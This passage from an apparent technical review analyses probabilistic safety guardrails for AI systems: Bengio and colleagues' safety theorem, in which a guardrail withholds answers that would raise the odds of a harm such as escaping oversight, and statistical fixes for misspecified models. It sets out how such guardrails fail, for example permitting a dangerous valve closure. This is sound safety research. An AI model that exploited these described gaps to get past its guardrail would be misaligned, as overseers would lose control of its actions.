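The paper's safety theorem does not use Requirement 3.11, and it measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth. Here $P_n$ is the ideal posterior given $n$ observations, and $Q$ is the Predictor trained to approximate it. The designer specifies a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail withholds any answer that, according to $Q$, would raise the log odds of $H$ too much.

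These estimates approximate the posterior average over causal models, whereas the earlier harm bounds took a maximum over a credible set. A far-fetched theory of disaster therefore counts only in proportion to its posterior probability, so the guardrail can avoid the paralysis of the 100-bit example. But it loses the protection of taking the maximum.

To judge a whole deployment, Bengio and colleagues define the residual risk of a Predictor as

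$$a_H(Q) = \max\big\{0,\ \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{guarded } Q) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{always withhold})\big\}$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is its log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A Predictor is dangerous if this figure exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designer has chosen. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

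The two factors come from sorting all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from $P_n$ on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. The proof only sums over the bands, so the bound's usefulness depends on whether both factors are small.

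They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not select for dangerous ones. Their example for $R_{\text{shell}}$ is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each user, or 10,000 turns in all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

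The independence matters, though, because if a single false belief about what harms vulnerable people causes all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues count errors as departures from $P_n$, and argue that a Predictor with such a belief would usually be far from $P_n$ and so score badly in training. This defence fails if $P_n$ itself gives too little weight to the mechanism that causes the harm, because a Predictor can then make all 10,000 errors by copying $P_n$ perfectly.

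The relief valve example shows how this affects the definition of danger. Suppose the posterior has settled on the sensor theory, under which the chance of an explosion is 1 per cent with the valve closed and 0.5 per cent with it open. Allowing the agent to close the valve then raises the log odds by 0.7. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 1, a Predictor that allows this does not count as dangerous under the definition. But the true chance with the valve closed is 40 per cent, so if 0.5 per cent is right for the open valve, the true rise is 4.9.

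The argument therefore needs a further assumption, called guardrail adequacy: $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$. Under this assumption, a guardrail running on the ideal posterior would keep the risk of the whole deployment within the limit. The paper notes that checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. If the guardrail allows 1,000 answers that each raise the log odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2 per cent. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leaves the details to future work.

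An appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches $P_n$, so its residual risk approaches that of $P_n$, which is acceptable if the guardrail is adequate. But adequacy is still judged by $P_n$'s own estimate of the risk, so in the valve example the guardrail can be adequate even though the plant explodes two times in five.

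Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the posterior to be cautious. If the data leave it unclear whether a mechanism is harmful, the posterior should still give some probability to harm, which raises the risk estimate. The same applies when the meaning of a statement is ambiguous, so a reading of "harm" that covers unrecorded accidents should keep some probability unless the data rule it out. If the evidence points to a hidden malicious agent, a posterior that gives this agent substantial probability also predicts the harm it would do. When uncertainty is large, the guardrail should withhold its answer.

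All of these depend on the dangerous possibility having noticeable posterior mass. A universal prior guarantees that the mass is above zero, but a theory of catastrophe with a posterior of $10^{-30}$ has no practical effect on an average. Averaging over every possible explanation is also intractable, so the design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes a small number of relevant statements for the Predictor to evaluate. If neither the Explainer nor the Predictor's network represents a hazard, the hazard's positive prior in the calculation of the ideal posterior does not affect the estimate.

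The theorems do not establish whether $P_n$ accounts for the relevant hazards, which depends on whether the finite dataset contains enough information about them. LawZero likewise says that the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Errors caused by a hazard missing from the posterior are also honest mistakes, but the same error can recur every time the hazard comes up.

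## Weakening the update and bounds that need no true theory

A designer who cannot complete the candidate set can still make the guardrail discard theories more slowly. In the relief valve example, 98 days of alarm records removed the only theory under which closing the valve was dangerous. Bayes' rule gives each record full weight, which is right if one of the theories is true. When all of them are false, there is a case for giving each record less weight. Another approach is to bound the prediction error of whichever theories the system uses, without trying to find the true one.

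### Counting each observation for less

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)^\eta}{\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{M}} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)^\eta}$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the posterior always equals the prior. In between, a pessimistic theory takes $1/\eta$ times as long to leave the credible set as it does under Bayes' rule. At $\eta = 0.1$, ten observations count as much as one does under Bayes' rule, so a theory that would have left after 92 observations stays for about 920, and the pressure theory in the valve example stays for about 980 days instead of 98. After that, the guardrail permits the closed valve, because a fixed $\eta$ only delays the theory's exclusion.

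Learning slows just as much when the true theory is present. In the original coin example, suppose that theory A (a fair coin, 1 per cent harm) is true and theory B (80 per cent heads, 30 per cent harm) has a prior of 0.1. The rule of Proposition 3.3 then overestimates the harm for 54 tosses at $\eta = 0.1$, compared with five or six at full strength. If B is true and has a prior of one in a million, the same rule underestimates the harm for about 540 tosses instead of 54. Tempering keeps the guardrail close to its prior for longer, which is safe only if the prior gives the dangerous theories enough weight. A theory that gave probability zero to something that happened also remains ruled out, since zero to any positive power is zero.

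In return, the guarantees for the credible set get stronger. Let $R_t$ be the ratio from the bound for substitute theories, the mixture's probability for the data divided by the truth's. Raising a number to a power below 1 is a concave operation, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\left(\frac{P_\tau(z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}\right)^{\eta} \le R_t^{\,\eta}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, $R_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ at all times. A theory $s$ with prior $w$ that has lost $L_t$ nats to the truth therefore satisfies

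$$P_\eta(s \mid z_{1:t}) \ge \delta^{\eta}\, w\, e^{-\eta L_t}$$

at all times, with the same probability. If $s$ is the true theory, $L_t$ is zero. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, its posterior then never falls below 74 per cent of its prior, where the ordinary posterior guarantees only 5 per cent.

With a substitute for the true theory, the harm bound holds until $L_t$ exceeds $\ln(w/\alpha)/\eta - \ln(1/\delta)$. In the earlier example, with $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, this limit rises from 6.2 nats to 89. A substitute that loses 0.001 nats per observation reaches the limit after about 89,000 observations instead of 6,200. The bound can still be too low by as much as the substitute understates the harm.

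Tempering can also protect the best-fitting theory when every theory is false. When the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, Ville's inequality does not protect A, because the odds on B rise in expectation. With tempering, the expected multiplier of those odds per toss is $0.6 \times 1.6^\eta + 0.4 \times 0.4^\eta$. This is at most 1 for any $\eta$ up to about 0.38, so Ville's inequality protects A again in that range. The cutoff depends on the true chance of heads, so the designer cannot calculate it and needs some way to choose $\eta$ from the data.

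### A regression that misleads Bayes' rule

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrate the problem on linear regression. The learner models an outcome as a weighted sum of predictors plus normally distributed noise. The learner averages over 51 models, which use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 predictors. Only the first four predictors actually affect the outcome, each with a weight of 0.1.

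In all the models, the noise has the same variance for every observation, but in the data it does not. A fair coin flip determines whether each observation is easy or ordinary. In an easy observation, the outcome and all the predictors are exactly zero. In an ordinary one, the noise has variance 1/20. The overall noise variance is 1/40, and the best-fitting theory has this variance and the four correct weights. The candidate set therefore contains a theory that predicts the outcome as well as possible. For comparison, Grünwald and van Ommen ran a version without easy observations, in which the noise always had variance 1/40 and the model was correct.

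Standard Bayesian averaging did very well when the model was correct, but with the easy observations it put most of its posterior on models with far too many predictors. Its expected squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen about 100 observations, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 possible predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many, as in the classification example of Grünwald and Langford that inspired the design.

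The easy observations lie exactly on the correct line, but they cause trouble because the posterior mixes many overfitted models, and this mixture has a very small variance when all the predictors are zero. The mixture gains more log-likelihood on the easy observations than it loses on the others, so it predicts the data better than the best single theory, although the models in it predict badly. In one run, it was more than 30 nats ahead of the best-fitting theory after about 90 observations. If the data had come from a theory drawn from the prior, the mixture would have had less than one chance in ten trillion of beating that theory by so much.

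Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the experiment was "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave like this. Still, one false assumption about noise spoiled the estimates of everything else, in a set-up far more ordinary than an infinite list of classifiers.

### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries a range of learning rates $\eta$, in these experiments 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each $\eta$, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far, and measures how badly that posterior predicts the next one. It adds up these losses and picks the $\eta$ with the smallest total.

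The choice of loss matters because choosing $\eta$ by the ordinary Bayesian loss tends to give a value close to 1, which leaves the regression problem unsolved. The ordinary loss averages the theories' probabilities for the next observation and then takes the negative logarithm. SafeBayes takes the negative logarithm for each theory first and then averages, which gives the expected loss of a single theory drawn at random from the posterior. If two theories have equal posterior probability and give the next observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.69 nats and the SafeBayes loss is 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only by mixing bad theories. The two losses nearly agree when the posterior is concentrated on theories that make similar predictions.

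In the regression with easy observations, SafeBayes consistently chose values below 1. It needed about twice as many observations as in the correct-model version to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the data carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. A theorem that Grünwald proved in 2012 gives SafeBayes some support. The average of its successive posteriors concentrates on the best-fitting theory if the theories' probabilities for any observation differ by at most a fixed factor and the prior puts enough mass near that theory.

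Concentrating on the best-fitting theory is the right goal for regression, where that theory also predicts the outcome best. In the valve example, the best-fitting theory is the sensor theory, which badly understates the danger. The SafeBayes loss is on average lowest at $\eta = 1$, because faster learning leads to fewer random draws of the pressure theory, which predicts alarms less well than the sensor theory. SafeBayes therefore does not protect against the closed valve.

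*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews other ways to set the learning rate. Several try to make credible intervals contain the best-fitting value as often as their stated probability implies. For the statistician who assumed a variance of 1 when the real variance was 4, setting $\eta$ to 1/4 doubles the width of her 95 per cent interval and restores its coverage.

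Jewson points out that a single learning rate cannot in general do this for every parameter. If the statistician also measures a second quantity whose variance she has right, an $\eta$ of 1/4 makes its interval twice as wide as necessary. A guardrail could use the smallest $\eta$ that any quantity requires, but it would then be too cautious about the others. This would correct the guardrail's uncertainty about the best-fitting theory, but not that theory's harm estimates.

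### Conditioning on data that are nearly right

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that some ideal data follow one of the theories exactly, and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted copy. Bayes' rule conditions on the ideal data being identical to the recorded ones. The coarsened posterior conditions only on their being close, meaning that the KL divergence between the proportions of outcomes in the two datasets is below some limit. Researchers seldom know the right limit, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean $1/c$. (They write $\alpha$ for $c$, but here $\alpha$ is the level of the credible set.) The result is approximately a tempered posterior whose power falls as the number of observations $n$ grows:

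$$\eta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/c}$$

The $n$ observations together count for $n\eta_n$ ordinary ones, which is always fewer than $c$.

In their example, a team tests whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. The team gives this hypothesis a prior of one half and spreads the rest evenly over all other success rates. It expects corruption to shift the recorded rate by about 0.02, which corresponds to $c = 1{,}250$. If the recorded rate is 51 per cent, the hypothesis's ordinary posterior probability approaches zero as data accumulate, while its coarsened probability settles at about 96 per cent. If the recorded rate is 56 per cent, a larger shift than the expected corruption can explain, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.3 per cent.

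With coarsening, the evidence against a pessimistic theory stops growing. If the theory fits worse than the best one by $\Delta$ nats per observation, the log odds against it level off at $c\Delta$. With equal priors, it stays in the credible set permanently if $c\Delta$ is below about $\ln(1/\alpha)$. In the valve example, with $\alpha = 0.01$, this requires a $c$ below 98. To benefit fully, the guardrail has to use the highest estimate in the credible set rather than the posterior average. At $c = 50$ the pressure theory's posterior settles at about 9 per cent, so the highest estimate stays at 50 per cent and the guardrail never permits the closed valve. The posterior average settles at about 5 per cent, so a guardrail that used it with the threshold of 10 per cent would still permit the explosion.

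The bound for substitute theories also improves. If observations are independent, a substitute that loses $\ell$ nats per observation on average now counts as having lost at most about $c\ell$ in total. Its guarantee lasts indefinitely if this total is comfortably below $\ln(w/\alpha)$. With $c = 1{,}250$ and the earlier values of $w$ and $\alpha$, any loss rate well under 0.007 nats per observation is low enough, so the guarantee for the substitute that loses 0.001 nats per observation in effect never expires.

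Coarsening even fixes the problem in the example of the fair coin and two equally wrong theories, where a typical million tosses gave odds of about $10^{176}$ to 1. Tempering with a fixed $\eta$ of 0.1 still leaves odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. With $c = 1{,}250$, the coarsened odds are 1.7 to 1, and they get closer to 1 to 1 as the proportion of heads approaches one half.

But if the true theory is among those considered, weakening the update also helps false theories stay in the credible set. Suppose a fair-coin theory is true, $c$ is 50 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A theory with an equal prior and a 70 per cent chance of heads then stays in the credible set however many times the coin is tossed, if half the tosses land tails. If that theory predicts that a harmless action will cause disaster, the guardrail blocks the action permanently. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that coarsened posteriors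 can be too spread out when the corruption is smaller than expected. The designer of the valve guardrail would have to choose a $c$ below 98 without knowing that limit, because it depends on how the pressure theory compares with the truth.

Finding a suitable $c$ by rule of thumb may require running the sampling algorithm dozens of times, as Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. In their experiments, coarsening was robust in many scenarios but failed in some simple ones, and it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

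Another measure of closeness, considered in *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023), is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. A theory that wrongly rules out a very rare outcome can still be close to the truth under this distance, even though its KL divergence is infinite. The paper's method re-weights individual observations and, for large samples, approximately finds the theory with the highest coarsened likelihood.

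### PAC-Bayes bounds on average error

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") do not require a true theory. They give an upper limit on how often the theories a system uses will be wrong on new cases, based on how often those theories were wrong on old ones.

Suppose that each theory makes a yes-or-no forecast of harm, and that the designer has $n$ independent cases with a record of whether harm occurred. Let $r(\tau)$ be the fraction of these that theory $\tau$ got wrong, and $R(\tau)$ its expected error rate on new cases from the same source. The designer fixes a prior $\pi$ before seeing the data. She can then choose any distribution $\rho$ over the theories, even one that depends on the data. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, presents a theorem by Seeger, in a version improved by Maurer. Together with Pinsker's inequality,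 it implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}[R(\tau)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}[r(\tau)] + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \parallel \pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 cases, a divergence of 50 nats from the prior and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 8.3, and the square root of 58.3/20,000 is 0.054. If the theories were wrong in 10 per cent of the old cases, their expected error rate on new ones is at most 15.4 per cent. If they made no errors on the old cases, the original theorem gives a much tighter limit of 0.6 per cent.

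The theorem holds whether or not any theory is true, because it relies only on averages. For a theory chosen in advance, the observed error rate is an average of independent draws with expected value $R(\tau)$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. The divergence term accounts for choosing theories after seeing the data. If $\rho$ puts all its weight on one theory, this term equals the negative logarithm of that theory's prior, so 50 nats corresponds to a prior of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

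The designer can calculate everything on the right-hand side, including the prior of the theories she uses, whereas the harm bound requires her to guess the prior of a theory she cannot identify. PAC-Bayes bounds also handle long theories better. A theory of 1,000 bits, which required $\alpha$ below $10^{-302}$ in the credible set, contributes 693 nats here and gives a margin of 0.19.

Even so, a rich enough set can make the bound useless. Alquier gives the example of a simple neural network with about a million weights, each either −1 or 1. With 10,000 training images, the bound on its error rate exceeds 1 even if the network classifies every image correctly. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative bounds for practical neural networks, and later work has tightened them.

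A PAC-Bayes bound could certify how often a guardrail misses harm in routine operation, but it cannot replace the harm bound, because it limits only the average error. With a margin of 0.054, a theory that made no errors in the sample could still be wrong every time in a context that makes up 5 per cent of new cases. Even with the sharper limit for perfect records, the designer would need about 600,000 error-free cases to rule out constant error in a context that comes up once in 10,000 cases. She also needs cases in which somebody recorded the harm correctly. She has none for the closed valve, and collecting them would mean blowing up the plant.

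Dependent data are a smaller obstacle. Alquier explains that the proofs use independence only to apply Hoeffding's inequality or a similar one, so they still work if an inequality for dependent data can replace it. Martingale inequalities can do this when an agent chooses each action based on earlier results, because the running sum of a theory's errors, each minus its expected value given the past, is a martingale. The resulting bound covers the average error over the contexts that the agent visited. It no longer applies if the agent moves to a different mixture of contexts, as it does when it searches for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

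### Why the ordinary posterior drops useful theories

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) uses PAC-Bayes bounds to argue that the ordinary posterior is a poor choice of $\rho$ when every theory is false.

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the ordinary posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes bound on the average loss of a single theory drawn from $\rho$. A Bayesian system, however, predicts with the mixture of all the theories. By Jensen's inequality, the mixture's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, and it can be much lower. As data accumulate, minimising the average leads to the best single theory, even if some mixture would predict better. When the true theory is in the set, no mixture can predict better than it does, and the posterior concentrates on it.

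Masegosa proposes a tighter bound that subtracts a term for the variance of the theories' predictions, which favours distributions over theories that disagree. One of his examples is a linear regression in which the real noise is larger than the model assumes. The ordinary posterior concentrates on one line and underestimates the spread of the data. The distribution that minimises the new bound covers lines at many heights, which together reproduce the spread. In experiments with neural networks, this approach also improved predictions on new data.

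In the example of the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the ordinary posterior gives all its weight to A in the long run, although a mixture with one third on B would be exactly right. Minimising Masegosa's bound gives B about 13 per cent. This is less than one third, but it is enough to keep B permanently in the credible set at $\alpha = 0.005$, and with it the harm estimate of 30 per cent.

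SafeBayes aims to make the posterior concentrate on the best-fitting theory. Masegosa disagrees with this aim because he regards such concentration as the main reason Bayesian prediction does badly under misspecification. The disagreement is partly about the task. SafeBayes protects estimates that make sense only within a single theory, such as regression weights, while Masegosa wants the best forecast from all the theories together. A guardrail that takes a maximum over theories benefits more from Masegosa's approach, which spreads posterior weight across theories, as long as the dangerous theory keeps some weight.

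In the valve example, both theories predict too many alarms, and the pressure theory is further off. Mixing it in can only make the forecast of alarms worse, so with enough data Masegosa's method gives it no weight. The pressure theory's forecast for the closed valve is much closer to the truth than the sensor theory's, but that accuracy doesn't show in the alarm records and so doesn't raise its weight.

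## Reasoning with sets of distributions

In the valve example, both theories of the alarms were exact probability distributions, and both were false. A vaguer theory, such as "the alarm sounds on 15 to 40 per cent of days", would have been true. Such a theory corresponds to a set of distributions and is true if the set contains the distribution that generates the data. A designer who cannot write down the true distribution may still be able to write down a set that contains it. The guardrail can then evaluate each action using the distribution in the set that gives the highest probability of harm.

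### A margin around each theory

The simplest such set consists of a theory and every distribution close to it. Suppose the theory $\tau$ puts the chance of harm from an action at $h_\tau(x)$. The designer picks a radius $r$ and replaces this figure with the highest harm probability within $r$ nats of it:

$$h^{r}_\tau(x) = \max\big\{q : d(q \parallel h_\tau(x)) \le r\big\}, \qquad d(q \parallel h) = q\ln\frac{q}{h} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-h}$$

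If the theory predicts a 1 per cent chance of harm and $r$ is 0.02 nats in that context, the upper bound on the probability of harm is about 3.6 per cent. At that value the two terms of $d$ are 0.045 and −0.025, which add up to 0.02. If $r$ is 0.1 nats, the bound is about 8 per cent.

The guardrail uses the largest inflated estimate in the credible set. If the set contains a theory within $r$ nats of the truth about this action, that largest estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability, so the bound for substitute theories does not need the error term $e_s(x)$. The substitute must still stay in the credible set, so the guarantee no longer holds once the substitute's likelihood has fallen too far below the true theory's.

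*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) finds the worst distribution in such a ball by exponential tilting. This method multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\lambda \times \text{loss}}$ and rescales, with $\lambda$ just large enough to reach the edge of the ball. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, tilting multiplies the odds of harm by a constant, about 3.7 in the example.

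Watson and Holmes also allow the ball to surround a Bayesian posterior. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that a ball of fixed radius around a very concentrated posterior is tiny, so the decision looks robust even if the model is badly wrong. After 1,000 days of alarm records in the valve example, a ball of 0.02 nats around the posterior raises the weight of the pressure theory to only about 0.05 per cent, which raises the average harm estimate from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent. A ball of the same radius around the sensor theory's forecast gives 3.6 per cent whatever the posterior is.

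Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation, who choose decisions by their worst result over a set of distributions, have built sets from posteriors in other ways. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) compares two. The first contains every distribution within $\epsilon$ nats of the posterior average of the theories, and the second contains every distribution whose average divergence from the individual theories is at most $\epsilon$. Before any alarm records arrive, the average harm estimate for the closed valve is 25.5 per cent, and the first set with $\epsilon = 0.02$ includes estimates up to 34.5 per cent. With the same $\epsilon$, the second set is empty, because the theories' forecasts of 1 and 50 per cent are too far apart for any distribution to be near both. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024), once the posterior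 has settled on the best-fitting theory, this second set contains just the distributions within $\epsilon$ nats of that theory.

### Who supplies the radius

After the pressure theory drops out of the credible set, a radius of 0.02 nats is too small to protect the plant, because the inflated estimate of 3.6 per cent is still below the guardrail's threshold of 10 per cent. The designer needs a radius of at least 0.145 nats to block the closed valve, and 1.18 nats to cover the true figure of 40 per cent. The sensor theory's good record on alarms gives her no reason to choose a radius that large.

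The designer must supply $r$ from outside knowledge, because data limit it only for actions that somebody has tried. If an action has caused no harm in 100 trials, a true harm probability above 3 per cent is implausible at the usual 5 per cent level, which justifies a radius of about 0.013 around a forecast of 1 per cent. Before the first trial, nothing justifies any finite radius. After the trials, the designer can calculate the 3 per cent limit directly from the results and hardly needs the theory.

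A radius set on the whole distribution only weakly limits the probability of harm in rare contexts. With a radius of 0.02 nats, the true probability of harm could be 58 per cent when the predicted probability is 1 per cent, in a context that makes up 1 per cent of observations.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give an example of how a model that fits well can greatly understate the chance of extreme values. Suppose a normal distribution has the correct mean and standard deviation. It puts the chance of a value six or more standard deviations from the mean at about two in a billion, but other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation put it as high as 1 in 36. They concede that even a moderate amount of data would rule out such an extreme case. A distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat fatter tails is more plausible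 and much harder to detect. Even a small radius helps a lot here, since a radius of 0.02 nats raises the upper bound on the probability from two in a billion to about 0.16 per cent.

*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set of distributions from several training sets collected under different conditions, and derives error bounds with and without realizability. Differences between the training sets give some evidence of how much the world varies, but they can't show how a closed valve behaves if the valve was open in all of them.

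Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) point out in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* that, to be safe, a decision-maker with a wrong model has to enlarge the set of distributions until it contains the true one, which makes decisions overly conservative. They centre the set on a forecast designed to tolerate misspecification, and measure closeness by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions under two distributions. Their method did better on new data than other Bayesian and empirical methods in two standard problems where the data record the losses that matter: ordering stock before demand is known and choosing a portfolio.

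### Contamination and credal sets

Robust Bayesian statisticians often use an older kind of set called an ε-contamination class. It assumes that a theory $P$ is right except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability, which could go anywhere:

$$\{(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q : Q \text{ any distribution}\}$$

The highest harm probability in this set is $(1-\varepsilon)h + \varepsilon$, which is about 6 per cent when $h$ is 1 per cent and $\varepsilon$ is 5 per cent. If the theory gives harm zero probability, the highest value in the contamination set is still 5 per cent. In a KL ball of any finite radius it is zero, because any distribution that gives harm a positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the theory's forecast.

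Both kinds of set are credal sets, which are closed and convex sets of distributions that represent someone's uncertainty. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates them with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually offer the same price for a $100 bet on red or on black from the unknown urn, but they offer more for either bet on the known urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the chances of red and black must add up to 1 and so can't both be below a half. But if a person considers every chance of red between 40 and 60 per cent possible and values each bet by its worst case, both bets on the unknown urn are worth $40 and both bets on the known urn are worth $50.

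Adding all mixtures of the distributions in a set makes the set convex and, under this rule, leaves every worst case unchanged. A mixture cannot give a worse average result than the worst distribution in it.

### Bayesian brittleness

The guardrail described so far updates its original theories by Bayes' rule and then inflates their forecasts. A designer could instead allow for errors from the start by updating the prior together with a set of similar priors, but this can fail badly.

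Suppose she allows one millionth of the prior to go to any theory at all, and then observes 100 coin tosses. One possible theory gives probability 1 to the sequence that occurred and predicts that the next action will certainly cause harm. A fair-coin theory gives that sequence a probability of $2^{-100}$, so the posterior odds favour the first theory by about $10^{24}$ to 1. Another theory fits equally well but predicts no harm. The harm estimates in the updated set therefore run from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. If every theory has to treat the tosses as independent draws from one coin, and 50 of the 100 are heads, no theory fits better than the fair coin. The extra theory then keeps a weight of about one in a million, so the harm estimate hardly changes.

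Owhadi and colleagues prove that this sensitivity, which they call brittleness, is widespread when observations are continuous. They let each distribution in a Bayesian model shift by a distance of at most $\alpha$, measured either by total variation or by the Prokhorov metric, which also allows for small shifts in the values themselves. The data may be any sample of any size, recorded to a precision $\delta$. The result requires that the largest probability any theory in the model assigns to an interval of width $\delta$ shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, which is true of most standard continuous models. Then for any $\alpha > 0$, if $\delta$ is small enough, the posterior estimates in the enlarged set cover the entire range of values possible under the original prior.

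In one example, the task is to estimate the average of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, given a single measurement of 0.5. The original model has a parameter between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior, and its posterior estimate of the average is 0.5. The altered model differs only in a narrow range around 0.5, where the density under every theory with a parameter below 0.999 is multiplied by a billionth. Because the measurement falls in that range, those theories receive almost no posterior weight. The remaining theories have averages close to 1, so the estimate is also close to 1. A similar alteration gives an estimate close to 0.

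Fixing some features of the distribution does not prevent this. If the designer specifies only that the unknown average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the highest estimate of the average before any data is 0.5. One measurement accurate to a millionth raises the highest posterior estimate to at least 0.90, according to a formula that Owhadi and colleagues quote. They report similar results for any finite number of specified moments (averages of powers of the variable), although more moments require finer measurements.

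### Which notion of closeness matters

Owhadi and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that nobody would choose a model with a gap exactly where the measurement later fell. They reply that the worst prior always depends on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting the whole field. The second is that such priors make the observed data absurdly improbable. They reply with an example in which the question is how likely a value above 0.75 is, and the highest estimate before any data is 0.5. If every theory has to give the data the same probability, the highest estimate stays at 0.5, but nothing can be learned from the data. If the probabilities may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 either way, the highest estimate rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. If each observation's probability may differ by up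 to 10 per cent, 25 observations are enough to reach 0.99. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because a model can only learn from data to which its theories give different probabilities.

The objection has more force for a guardrail, whose designer fixes the prior before the data arrive. If the gap is a millionth wide, a measurement has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing in it under the original model. Owhadi and colleagues discuss this alternative, called qualitative robustness, which concerns how the posterior varies over all the data that might arrive. Under that definition, the posterior is stable if changes to the model are measured by KL divergence, but not necessarily if they are measured by total variation. For example, suppose the true distribution lies some distance from every theory with a positive prior. Moving one millionth of the prior to theories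 very near the truth changes the prior by at most a millionth in total variation, yet the new posterior converges on the truth and the old one never does.

This is Cromwell's rule again, which is reassuring for a designer who has thought of the missing theory. But if she approximates the posterior with a neural network or by sampling, the approximation can be accurate to a millionth in total variation and still give the true theory zero probability. She therefore has to control its error in KL divergence or something stricter. Even then, according to earlier work cited by Owhadi and colleagues, the sensitivity of posterior values to small changes, given the data, can grow without limit as data accumulate.

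According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), Bayesian inference is robust when the set of outcomes is finite, or when the priors in a class vary in only finitely many ways. Owhadi and colleagues also suggest using coarser models and fixing the measurement precision. Coarsened posteriors follow a similar idea, since they condition on the model generating data close to the observed data.

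### How infra-Bayesianism updates a set

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. They presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the forum names Vanessa and Diffractor. Their starting point is that an agent embedded in the world it models cannot compute a perfect description of that world, but may still learn some of its properties. In their example, every second digit of a sequence is 0. The set of all distributions with that property is then a true hypothesis, however complicated the other digits are.

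For each plan, the agent calculates the expected reward under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a set, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. But the agent can assign an ordinary prior probability to each of several sets.

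Sets of distributions are harder to update than to use for choosing actions. In an example from the 2020 introduction, an agent sees a fair coin land and then names a side, with Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In the COPY environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the REVERSE HEADS environment, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it names, and after heads it earns 1 for naming tails and 0 for naming heads.

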